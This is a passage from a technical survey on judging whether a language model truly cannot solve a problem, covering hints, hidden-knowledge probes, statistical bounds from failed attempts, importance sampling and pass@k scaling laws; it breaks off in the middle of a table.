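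Testing many hint lengths also gives the model many attempts. If its unaided success probability is 0.05 and the hints are useless, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. The model may therefore have succeeded by chance on the shortest hint that appears to work.

### A worked example of an easier problem

Lu and colleagues tried a less direct hint on 98 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b had never solved, apparently in eight attempts each. They kept only problems on which every failed response had ended normally, so the length limit wasn't to blame. Their test had three steps:

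1. Five stronger models attempted each problem until one produced a solution that matched the known answer.
2. From that solution, they extracted a "blueprint", a description of the essential reasoning steps and how these fit together.
3. A model wrote an easier problem that needed some of the same steps, and gpt-oss-120b received this problem and its worked solution as an example before trying the original again.

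Another model checked that the example didn't reveal the original solution. Lu and colleagues used only the first example generated for each problem, so they couldn't pick the one that worked best.

With the example in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average success rate rose from 0 to 46.9%. On a separate set of about 1,250 problems with no success in eight attempts, eight new attempts without an example solved 9.5% of the problems, and only 1.7% of the individual attempts were correct. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to be explained by luck on new attempts.

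It is less clear what the model was missing. A model that succeeds almost half the time after one example can evidently carry out the steps, so its difficulty may have been in thinking of them, although Lu and colleagues treat the blueprint as describing a capability the model lacks. The example's author had seen a full solution and chose which steps to demonstrate, which can amount to telling the model which method to use. The test shows that gpt-oss-120b could finish most of these problems with that help, but it doesn't show that the model would have found the method alone in any practical number of attempts.

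Some of the effect here may come from seeing any careful worked solution, so an example from an unrelated problem would have been a useful control. In the experiment by Labiad and colleagues, mismatched concepts still produced about a quarter of the gain.

### Problems that stayed unsolved

Even with the trained concepts, the large model failed to solve 608 of the 1,000 DeepMath problems after 128 attempts. On the olympiad-style set, about 81% of the 1,382 problems stayed unsolved. The concepts came from a 7-billion-parameter model that may also have been unable to produce the right method, so the large model might have solved some of these problems with better hints.

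The 20 problems left over from the blueprint test had better hints. A stronger model had solved each of them, and its answer matched the key, so a wrong key is an unlikely explanation. However, each problem got only one example, which covered some of the steps and may have left out the one the model was missing.

Fan and colleagues grouped problems that remained unsolved at every hint length with those that needed the full reasoning. This group made up about 38% of the 1,000 problems they prepared for training, so at most about 38% remained unsolved.

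On HumanEval, 35 of the 164 problems remained unsolved even at the best setting. Lamont and colleagues limited responses to 64 tokens, which may have been too few for a correct program on some of these problems.

In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, about 21% of attempts failed even when the prompt contained the complete reference solution and the model only had to rephrase it. Difficulty in finding the method can't explain those failures. The model may have made mistakes in rewriting the solution, or the automatic check may have rejected a correct answer in an unexpected form.

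## Answers a model can recognise but does not produce

When every attempt at a question fails, it is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't have the information. A researcher can check this by supplying the correct answer and testing whether anything in the model separates it from wrong ones. Suppose a model never names the author of an obscure novel. There are three possible reasons:

1. The model lacks the information, so no score computed from it favours the real author over other plausible names.
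2. The model has the information, and might complete a sentence about the novel correctly, but when asked the question it scores some wrong names above the right one.
3. The model scores the right name above every wrong one but almost never generates it.

The success probability s can be close to zero in all three cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by sampling alone. The third case is possible because researchers can use a model to score an answer in several ways, and generation depends on only one of these scores, the probability the model assigns to the answer.

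### Measuring knowledge by ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by comparing pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. The measure, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. A K of 1, which they call full knowledge, means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

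They compare four scores. Three are external, meaning they use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The fourth is internal and comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state after the model has processed the question and answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The model has "hidden knowledge" if the probe gives a higher average K than every external score.

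One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
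| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K, the share of pairs ordered correctly, is 3/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, although it gives even the highest-ranked answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

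### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they followed four steps:

1. They took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. The prompt told the model to return only the answer.
2. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, marked each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the known one.
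3. If the known answer was missing from the samples, as happened on 64% of the questions, they added it by hand.
4. They scored every answer by all four methods and calculated K.

The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. The best external score was always P(True), so even without a probe the models were better at checking answers than at generating them.

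On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the known answer above every wrong one although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which counted only questions where the model had sampled no correct answer in any wording and the known answer's generation probability was below 0.01. The difference probably comes from questions like the Volvo one, where the model sampled "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". The probability condition can hardly have excluded any questions, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from only about one in 23,000 sets of 1,000 samples.

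These missing answers also limited how much a probe could help in practice. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the known correct answer was added to the samples, the same method reached 32.0%.

### Could the probe have learned the facts?

Researchers train a probe on answers marked right or wrong, so the probe might learn the facts from those labels. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 separate questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also ensured that no couple in the test appeared in training with the names reversed. The probe was linear, with one weight for each number in the hidden state, and it worked nearly as well with half as much training data. Such a probe cannot store facts about questions it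 has never seen.

The researchers trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the subject, which wouldn't help it rank several answers to one question.

These controls make memorised facts an unlikely explanation, but they do less to rule out shortcuts. The correct answers in training all matched a database entry exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2. The probe may therefore have learned to prefer names that look like database entries, which would favour the answers added by hand, since those were database entries. It could also give a high score to a company that was often the correct answer in training. Repeated answers can't explain the whole gap, though, because it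 also appeared for questions about spouses, where answers rarely repeat.

A correct answer can also rank first by luck when there are few wrong ones. In the Volvo example, a random order would place both correct answers at the top one time in 15. Luck should matter much less for the questions about spouses, because the models gave more than 200 different answers to each one on average.

Later work suggests that probes may rely on shortcuts. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, the signal of truth in its hidden states comes mainly from patterns in the answer itself. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logical arguments and tried to predict which were correct. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted this at least as well as probes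 on the hidden states, because many wrong answers were obvious fragments. Short names, such as those in *Inside-Out*, offer fewer clues, but the same comparison would be a useful check on that paper's results.

### Is the knowledge really hidden?

Villuri and colleagues also argue that most "hidden" knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's logits for YES and NO was larger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. Subtracting the same constant from every difference, to correct for the model's bias towards YES, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe outperformed the logits by less than one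 percentage point.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. But the size of such a gap depends on which output score the researchers choose for comparison. For Llama, the probe's lead was only 14% over P(True) but considerably larger over the two scores based on generating the answer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that a score from hidden states beat the probability of the answer's text by up to 32 percentage points on two factual benchmarks. That lead might be smaller over a score like P(True).

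It is also unclear what a correctness probe detects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where a model rejected its own correct answer or endorsed its own wrong one. Probes trained on mathematics and tested on film facts, or the reverse, tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, true or not. In *Inside-Out*, however, the probe beat P(True), which measures endorsement directly, so endorsement is unlikely to be all that the probe detects. K also counts only actual correctness, so a probe that merely followed the model's mistaken judgements would score badly.

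### Why the right answer doesn't come out

The first token settles much of a short answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy.

Supplying the correct first token also gives the model a hint. A model told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" may guess Paris without having learned the fact. To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer. They tested each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's, to which the model had assigned about the same probability. They used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely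 choices. The four models tested continued more confidently from the correct token on 60 to 67% of the questions, where chance would give 50%.

This recognition is real but too weak for the model to find the answer unaided. When Llama-3.1-8B tried 36 possible first characters and chose the best candidate by its own score, its results improved only slightly, although two-thirds of the questions had a correct candidate. The model's own wrong start usually scored higher than the right one.

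Larger models show a similar gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually completed it correctly when shown the text leading up to it, and as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 26 to 34% of them. GPT-5 answered 83% of questions correctly when they followed the order of the original text and 74% when they reversed it, but the reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form.

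A model can fail Calderon and colleagues' test even when it is able to produce the correct answer. It fails if it gets even one of the four questions right in only half of its eight responses, and more sampling would easily produce many of the answers that models fail on.

Written reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but did not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning raised pass@k for every k up to 100, even though most of the questions required only a single fact. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. Replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 20.6% to 26.2%.

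Recalling related facts helped too. Gemini named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but gave the right name after listing the earlier kings. The prompt in *Inside-Out* ruled out reasoning, so the same models may easily produce some of the answers missing from its 1,000 samples when they reason first.

### What a thousand failures say about ignorance

A run of failed attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, though how weak depends on the model. On the questions the three small models in *Inside-Out* never answered correctly, the probe ranked the right answer first about 13% of the time (7.2% out of 56%). The models may have lacked the information for most of the rest, though a better probe might find more. Missing information is a less likely explanation for stronger models. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's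 failures, even with reasoning, to facts it had encoded but failed to recall.

The claim that a model can rank an answer first and still fail to produce it in a thousand samples rests mainly on *Inside-Out*. Calderon and colleagues drew 8 responses per question, Sok and colleagues drew 16, and *Thinking to Recall* drew 100, so none of them repeated that test.

### Does the same happen in long reasoning?

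A model can store the name of a bus manufacturer during training, but it usually has to work out the solution to a new mathematics problem, so there may be no stored answer for a probe to find. Villuri and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-0.6B a list of an ant's moves on a grid and asking whether a proposed final position was correct. After two or three moves, a probe ranked a correct position above a wrong one 70% of the time. After four to six moves, the figure was 58%, close to chance. When the model couldn't do the calculation without writing out the steps, seeing the correct answer hardly helped it.

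A full written solution gives the model more to check. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that hidden states carry information about whether the intermediate answers in a long solution are correct, and that this signal is stronger in a reasoning model than in its non-reasoning counterpart. But shortcuts are a problem here too. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe choosing among four sampled answers to logic questions picked a correct one in 34 of 39 cases, compared with 23 expected by chance, but a selector that used only surface features such as length did so in 35.

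Both studies tested responses that the model had already produced, so they don't show that a model can recognise a solution it never generates. To test whether it can, researchers could place a reference solution among a model's failed attempts. They would first need to remove differences in style, perhaps by having the model rephrase the solution, because otherwise a probe could pick it out by style alone.

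A model is therefore less likely to rank a complete solution first but never write it than to do so with a short fact of this kind. The gap is more plausible for a single step of a solution. A model may recognise a useful theorem when shown it but rarely produce it while solving the problem. This would fit Labiad and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-32B solved more problems when it worked from its own list of ideas.

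## What a run of failures shows about one question

Even if a model can recognise an answer, a user still needs to know how many attempts the model would take to produce it. That number depends on s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When every attempt has failed, we can't calculate s from the failures, but we can rule out large values.

### An upper bound from failures alone

If n independent attempts have all failed, the probability of that result was (1 − s)^n, which gets smaller as s gets larger. To find the largest plausible s, choose a small probability α below which such a run would be too surprising, and solve for s:

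1. (1 − s)^n = α
2. 1 − s = α^(1/n)
3. s = 1 − α^(1/n)

Setting α = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on s, the success rate per attempt. If s were higher, n attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time. After 128 straight failures, the bound is about 2.3%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues made up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question. They calculate that the bound for a question with no success in 8,192 attempts is about 0.037%.

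The simpler formula −ln α / n approximates the bound well enough for most purposes. It works because α^(1/n) equals e^(ln α / n), and e^x is close to 1 + x when x is small. For α = 0.05, the formula gives 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. After 128 failures, it gives 2.34%, compared with 2.31% from the exact formula. After ten failures the gap is larger, at 30% compared with 26%.

A run of n failures doesn't show that the next n attempts will fail too. If s were exactly at the bound, those attempts would include a success 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that k further attempts have less than a 5% chance of including a success, one needs a run of about 58 times k failures, or 58,000 failures for 1,000 attempts.

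No number of failures proves that s is zero. However large n is, s could be 1/(100n), and n failures in a row would then have a 99% chance of happening. Proof has to come from the procedure itself, such as an output grammar that rules out the correct answer.

The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which answers are correct. On an unsolved problem, a researcher may instead want an upper limit on the probability of each answer that has not appeared. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, derive one while studying when to stop sampling for a majority vote. After t attempts, their bound is the smallest u for which (1 − u)^t / u is at most α, the accepted chance of error. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1/u answers can have a probability of u or more, and dividing by u allows for an error on any of them. After 1,000 attempts with α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.78%, compared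 with 0.30% for one answer named in advance. The bound holds whenever the researcher decides to stop. But it applies to each unseen answer separately, so their combined probability can still be large.

### How likely it is that s is zero

A 95% bound is not a 95% probability that s lies below it. To assign probabilities to values of s, we need a prior, which states how plausible each value was before the attempts. Let z be the prior probability that s is exactly zero. Let M be the average of (1 − s)^n over the positive values in the prior, which is the chance of n failures if s is above zero. If s is zero, the failures are certain, so Bayes' rule gives

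P(s = 0 after n failures) = z / (z + (1 − z) × M)

M shrinks as the number of failures, n, grows, so each failure makes it more likely that the model's chance of answering correctly is zero. How quickly that likelihood rises depends on how much of the prior lies on tiny positive chances.

Two example priors both give s = 0 a probability of one half. The first spreads the other half evenly over values from 0 to 1, so M is 1/(n + 1). The second spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, so s is as likely to lie between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹ as between 0.1 and 1. M is then about 1 − H/23, where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

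| Failures | Chance that s is zero, even spread | Chance that s is zero, spread over orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.2% | 56.7% |
| 8,192 | 99.99% | 63.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 72.7% |

After 128 failures, someone with the first prior is almost certain that the answer is impossible. Under that prior, s has a 90% chance of being above 0.1 if it is positive, so 128 failures rule out nearly everything except zero. Someone with the second prior has hardly changed their mind. The second prior seems more sensible for hard questions, because a long chain of uncertain steps easily produces a tiny s.

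The value of z should come from the decoding settings. If they leave at least one correct response possible, z is 0, and the formula gives 0 after any number of failures. The size of s is still uncertain. With z = 0, someone with the first prior can be 95% sure after 128 failures that s is below 2.3%, almost the same as the bound above. With the second prior, the bound is about 0.24%.

### Questions chosen because the model failed them

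Researchers often collect the questions that a model failed and test a new method on them. Some of those questions were already within the model's reach. If the model has a probability s = 0.005 of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it fails all of 128 attempts with probability 0.995¹²⁸, or 53%. After such a run of failures, it still has a 47% chance of solving the question at least once in another 128 attempts, with no change to the model or prompt.

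In general, if x is the chance that a whole batch fails, the chance that one batch fails and the next succeeds is x(1 − x), which is largest, at one quarter, when x is one half. For batches of 128, that happens at s = 0.0054, so the question above is close to the worst case. At s = 0.05, a whole batch fails only about once in 700 times. At s = 0.0005, a whole batch fails 94% of the time, but a fresh batch then succeeds only 6% of the time.

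The share of filtered questions that a fresh batch solves therefore depends on how s varies across the benchmark. The share would be about 50% if s were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and about 4% if s were spread over orders of magnitude, as in the second prior but without the extra weight on zero. Labiad and colleagues measured 19% on fresh attempts, which is between the two.

The filter also makes the 95% bound unreliable. Suppose s is 3% for every question on a benchmark. The model will fail all 128 attempts on about 2% of the questions, and for each of those the bound of 2.3% will be too low. The bound is valid for a question chosen before the attempts. If someone chose the question because the model failed it, a valid bound has to come from new attempts alone.

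### The probability of a reference solution

Someone who has a correct solution can calculate its probability without sampling. They run the question and the solution through the model once and multiply the solution's token probabilities, including the end marker's, under the same temperature and cut-off as in the sampling. If the verifier accepts the solution, s is at least this product.

This lower bound can be far below the true probability. Suppose a solution has 40 places where two wordings are equally good and equally probable. There are then 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, versions of it. If their total probability is 0.5, each version has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Scoring only one of them would suggest that the answer is out of reach, even though half of all attempts would succeed.

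*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on passages that models had memorised from their training data. Llama 1 13B continued a passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word with probability 0.143. Adding the probabilities of two nearly identical versions raised the total to 0.358. For some other passages, the exact text had a probability of zero, while near copies had a combined probability above 0.85. This can happen because sampling was restricted to the 40 most likely tokens at each step (top-k sampling), so the exact text has a probability of zero if any of its tokens is excluded.

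Beam search gives a better lower bound. At each step, the search extends every partial text by each token that the cut-off allows, then keeps the 20 or so most probable results. Finally, it adds up the probabilities of the texts that count as matches. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. On one passage, the bound was about 0.01, which was 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples, while 20 ordinary samples found no match.

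Beam search works well here because a memorised passage is among the model's most probable texts. A correct solution to a problem that the model keeps failing usually isn't among them, so the search would mostly find the model's most probable wrong answers. Cooper and colleagues also describe versions that drop a partial text once it differs too much from the target. Those could stay close to a reference solution, but they would miss correct solutions that use another method.

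For long reasoning, the probability of a single text is too small to be useful as a bound. Wu, Xuan and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to score reasoning written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical probability per token. On AIME 2024 questions that the small model had solved but a further-trained version had not, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a perplexity of 1.24. At that perplexity, a text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁹³, yet the small model had solved these questions within 8,192 attempts.

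Perplexity was higher on the questions that neither version solved, at 1.82 for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 8.76 for Claude's. This is consistent with the small model being further from a solution on those questions. But both figures come from the same questions and the same small model, so the difference between them reflects who wrote the reasoning. The small model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so its own style would be closer to DeepSeek-R1's than to Claude's. High perplexity on a reference solution may therefore mean only that the model would have written the solution differently.

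### Scoring the answer after sampled reasoning

Averaging over sampled texts avoids relying on one wording. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* to find the probability that a text contains a particular rare token. They generated ordinary texts and, at each position, recorded the model's probability of writing that token next, stopping once it had appeared. They then added up the probabilities for each text. The average of these sums over many texts equals the probability that the token appears at all.

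Every text contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. About one million texts from GPT-2 gave an estimate with a standard error of 0.74% for a token with a probability of about 4 in a billion. Estimating a probability of one in a billion by counting appearances would take about 10¹¹ texts to get the error down to even 10%.

The same calculation works for questions with a short final answer. One can sample 1,000 reasoning texts, stop each just before the answer, compute the probability of the correct answer at that point, and average the results. This can detect a correct answer that has a small probability after every reasoning text but never appears in the samples. It is of little use when the correct answer depends on a method the model rarely uses. Suppose one reasoning text in 10,000 uses the right method and then gives the right answer 90% of the time, while the others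 give it one time in a million. Then s, the overall probability of a correct answer, is about 0.00009. About 90% of the time, a sample of 1,000 texts will not include the right method, and the estimate will be 0.000001, about 90 times too low.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling addresses this problem by drawing from a modified model that succeeds more often and then correcting for the modification. Each correct response gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one, and each wrong response gets a weight of zero. The average weight across all responses is an estimate of s.

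Suppose a solution depends on one early choice, which the original model makes once in 10,000 attempts and the modified model makes half the time. If the two models are otherwise identical, each correct response has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 400 of 1,000 responses from the modified model are correct, the estimate is 400 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.00008. Sampling the original model 1,000 times would probably produce no correct response. The formula Agrawal and colleagues derived for hinted prompts, s = q × r, uses the same method with a hint in place of a modified model.

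The estimate is too low when the modified model's output leaves out some of the correct solutions. Suppose the original model reaches the answer by one method with probability 10⁻⁶ and by another with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶. If the sample from the modified model contains only solutions that use the first method, the estimate will be 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value. Repeated runs may all give nearly the same wrong estimate.

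Yang and colleagues trained a separate modified model for each event. The training raised the probability of the target token and penalised departures from the original model, to keep the modified model from producing the event in only a few ways. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with outputs of 10 to 50 tokens. Most events were the appearance of a given token, and the rarest had a probability of about one in a billion. After training, 128 samples were enough for a rough estimate of an event's probability. For 60 events on GPT-2 with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of 15 of the true value. For events this rare, the method usually needed thousands of times less computing than direct sampling, even including the training.

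The method did less well on events with several parts. When a text had to contain three given words in any order, the saving was 11-fold for the rarest combination, which had a probability of 4 in a million. For common events, training uses more computing than it saves. When the three words had to appear in a fixed order, which had a probability of 0.26%, the method took about 59 times as much computing as direct sampling.

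Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate how often a model produces rare texts without training a new model. Their program repeatedly cuts a text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours unusual scores. It then corrects the estimates for this bias. They used the method to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. It reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4 million direct samples could detect. For the most extreme texts, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so only the order of magnitude is reliable there.

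Yang and colleagues tried this search on five rare tokens. Its estimates were good for a token with a probability of 6 in 10,000 and fair for one at 1 in 100,000, but it never found the three rarer tokens and estimated their probabilities as zero. They hadn't tuned the search for each token, so better settings might improve the results. Two other methods also failed in their tests. A version of the cross-entropy method, which retrains the model on its most promising samples, produced two of the target tokens only once each in 64,000 samples. A method that repeatedly copies promising partial texts was no more efficient than direct sampling, because the copies soon came from only a handful of openings.

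### Splitting a rare event into stages

A rare event can also be broken into stages that are each fairly common. If an event has nine stages, and each has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the total probability is one in a billion. A few hundred samples are enough to measure each 10%. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of samples and score how close each one is to the event.
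2. Keep those above a threshold, and record what share they make up.
3. Copy the survivors and vary the copies at random, keeping them above the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the samples reach the event, then multiply the recorded shares.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a version of this on models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a given token would rank first when the input was random, so the randomness came from the input, not the sampling. The probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, and they used about 4 billion random inputs to get the reference values. Their method varied the hidden state, which is a list of numbers, instead of the text, because small changes to numbers are easier to control than changes to words.

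Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it gave an estimate of zero. An earlier method based on hidden states overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low. It may also reach hidden states that no real input can produce, and Parulekar and Liu say its estimates aren't certified bounds.

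None of these tests estimated the probability of solving a problem. Dorman and colleagues point out that if a property is almost always zero, the search needs a smoother score that rises as a text gets closer to having it. A grader that marks the steps of a solution could provide one. In the earlier example of forty steps with a 1/2 chance each, a 50% chance of at least one success took about 760 billion attempts. With 400 partial attempts per step, or 16,000 in total, the estimated share that passes each step has a relative error of about 5%, and under ideal conditions the product of all forty shares has an error of about 32%. In practice, the grader would have to recognise steps from more than one method, and the surviving texts would have to stay varied enough to represent all the ways of reaching each step.

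Importance sampling can still give a lower bound on s. Its estimate is never negative and, on fresh samples, its average is never above s. By Markov's inequality, such a quantity exceeds twenty times its average at most 5% of the time. One-twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower bound on s, which is 0.000004 in the example above. A small estimate gives no matching upper bound, because the modified model may have missed whole families of solutions.

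### A test for a single question

The following order puts the cheap checks first, since a fault in any of them would make a large sample useless.

1. Check the verifier. Give it a known correct solution in several formats, and confirm that the answer key is right.
2. Loosen the decoding rule. Remove top-k, top-p and any output grammar that could exclude the answer, set the temperature to a moderate value such as 1, and raise the length limit until few responses get cut off.
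3. Vary the prompt. Write a list of general instructions and rewordings before looking at any solution, and make a few attempts with each. If one works, the question is answerable, and fresh attempts with that prompt will show how often.
4. Sample. Choose the number of attempts from the budget that matters. To conclude that 100 attempts would probably fail, plan for about 6,000. Start each attempt from a new random seed, and report timeouts and cut-off responses separately from wrong answers.
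5. Calculate the bound. If all 6,000 attempts fail, s is below 0.05% with 95% confidence, for that prompt and those settings. If the attempts were spread at random over ten prompts, this limit applies to the average of the ten, and any single prompt could have an s of up to 0.5%.
6. Score a reference solution under the same decoding rule. A probability of zero points to a token that the settings still exclude. A positive probability proves that s is above zero and gives a lower bound, which may be many orders of magnitude below the upper one. Importance sampling may raise the lower bound, but only more attempts can bring the upper one down.

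## What a pass@k curve says about questions never solved

Few evaluators can sample a model 6,000 times on every question in a benchmark. They usually take a few dozen or a few hundred samples per question, plot pass@k against k, and judge where the curve seems to be heading. A curve that flattens at 80% may mean that the model can't solve the other 20%, but that depends on how the success probabilities are spread across the questions, and above all on how many are close to zero.

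### From a spread of probabilities to a curve

If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability s, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − s)^k, which decays exponentially with k. The benchmark's unsolved share, 1 − pass@k, is the average of these chances over all its questions, and it can fall much more slowly.

On a hypothetical benchmark where the share of questions with s below any value x is √x, a tenth of the questions have s below 0.01 and a hundredth have s below 0.0001.

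| Attempts k | Chance of no success, s = 0.1 | Chance of no success, s = 0.01 | Unsolved share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 67% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.004% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.89% |

At large k, the unsolved share falls by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10, each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. The share therefore follows a power law, proportional to k^(−1/2). The questions still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with s below about 1/k, and they make up about √(1/k) of this benchmark.

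Brown and colleagues found such power laws in real data for the negative logarithm of pass@k, which nearly equals the unsolved share once pass@k is close to 1. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how this fits with exponential decay on each question. They looked at Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and at attempts to make several well-known models comply with 159 harmful requests. The decay was exponential on each problem or request, but most of the averages across problems or requests followed a power law.

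Their theorem connects the shape of the curve to the density of s, which describes how thickly the questions are packed around each value:

1. If the density near zero behaves like C × s^(b − 1), for positive constants C and b, then for large k the negative logarithm of pass@k is approximately C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).
2. Conversely, if the negative logarithm of pass@k is approximately A × k^(−b) for large k, then under mild conditions the density near zero behaves like (A / Γ(b)) × s^(b − 1).

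Γ is the gamma function, which only contributes a constant here. In the example above, the density is ½ × s^(−1/2), so b and C are both ½ and Γ(½) is 1.77. The theorem gives an unsolved share of about 0.886/√k, which is 8.9% at k = 100. The exact value is 8.8%.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation of the first direction. The unsolved share is the integral of (1 − s)^k times the density. Substituting s = z/k turns (1 − s)^k into (1 − z/k)^k, which approaches e^(−z) as k grows. The density becomes C × (z/k)^(b − 1), and the change of variable adds another factor of 1/k. For large k, the unsolved share is therefore approximately C × k^(−b) times the integral of e^(−z) × z^(b − 1), and that integral is Γ(b) by definition.

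Without many questions whose s is near zero, the curve can fall faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this with Llama 3 8B, where attacks succeeded on every harmful request within the sampling budget, so no request had a tiny s. The curve for any real benchmark must eventually do the same if every s is positive, because a finite set of questions has a smallest s. A power law can describe the curve only before that happens.

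The exponent b shows how quickly the unsolved share falls as attempts increase. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted curves from Brown and colleagues' data and found exponents of about 0.35. At that rate, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes about 700 times as many attempts.

### A ceiling or a long tail

Suppose a share z of the questions has s = 0. The model never solves these, so pass@k approaches a ceiling of 1 − z as k grows. The theorem above doesn't allow for such a ceiling, because it assumes a smooth density with no positive share of questions at exactly s = 0.

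A pass@k curve can look the same whether the unsolved questions have a tiny probability of success or none. In both benchmarks below, 80% of the questions have s = 0.1. The other 20% have s = 0 in the first benchmark and s = 0.000001 in the second.

| Attempts k | pass@k with s = 0 on the rest | pass@k with s = 0.000001 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
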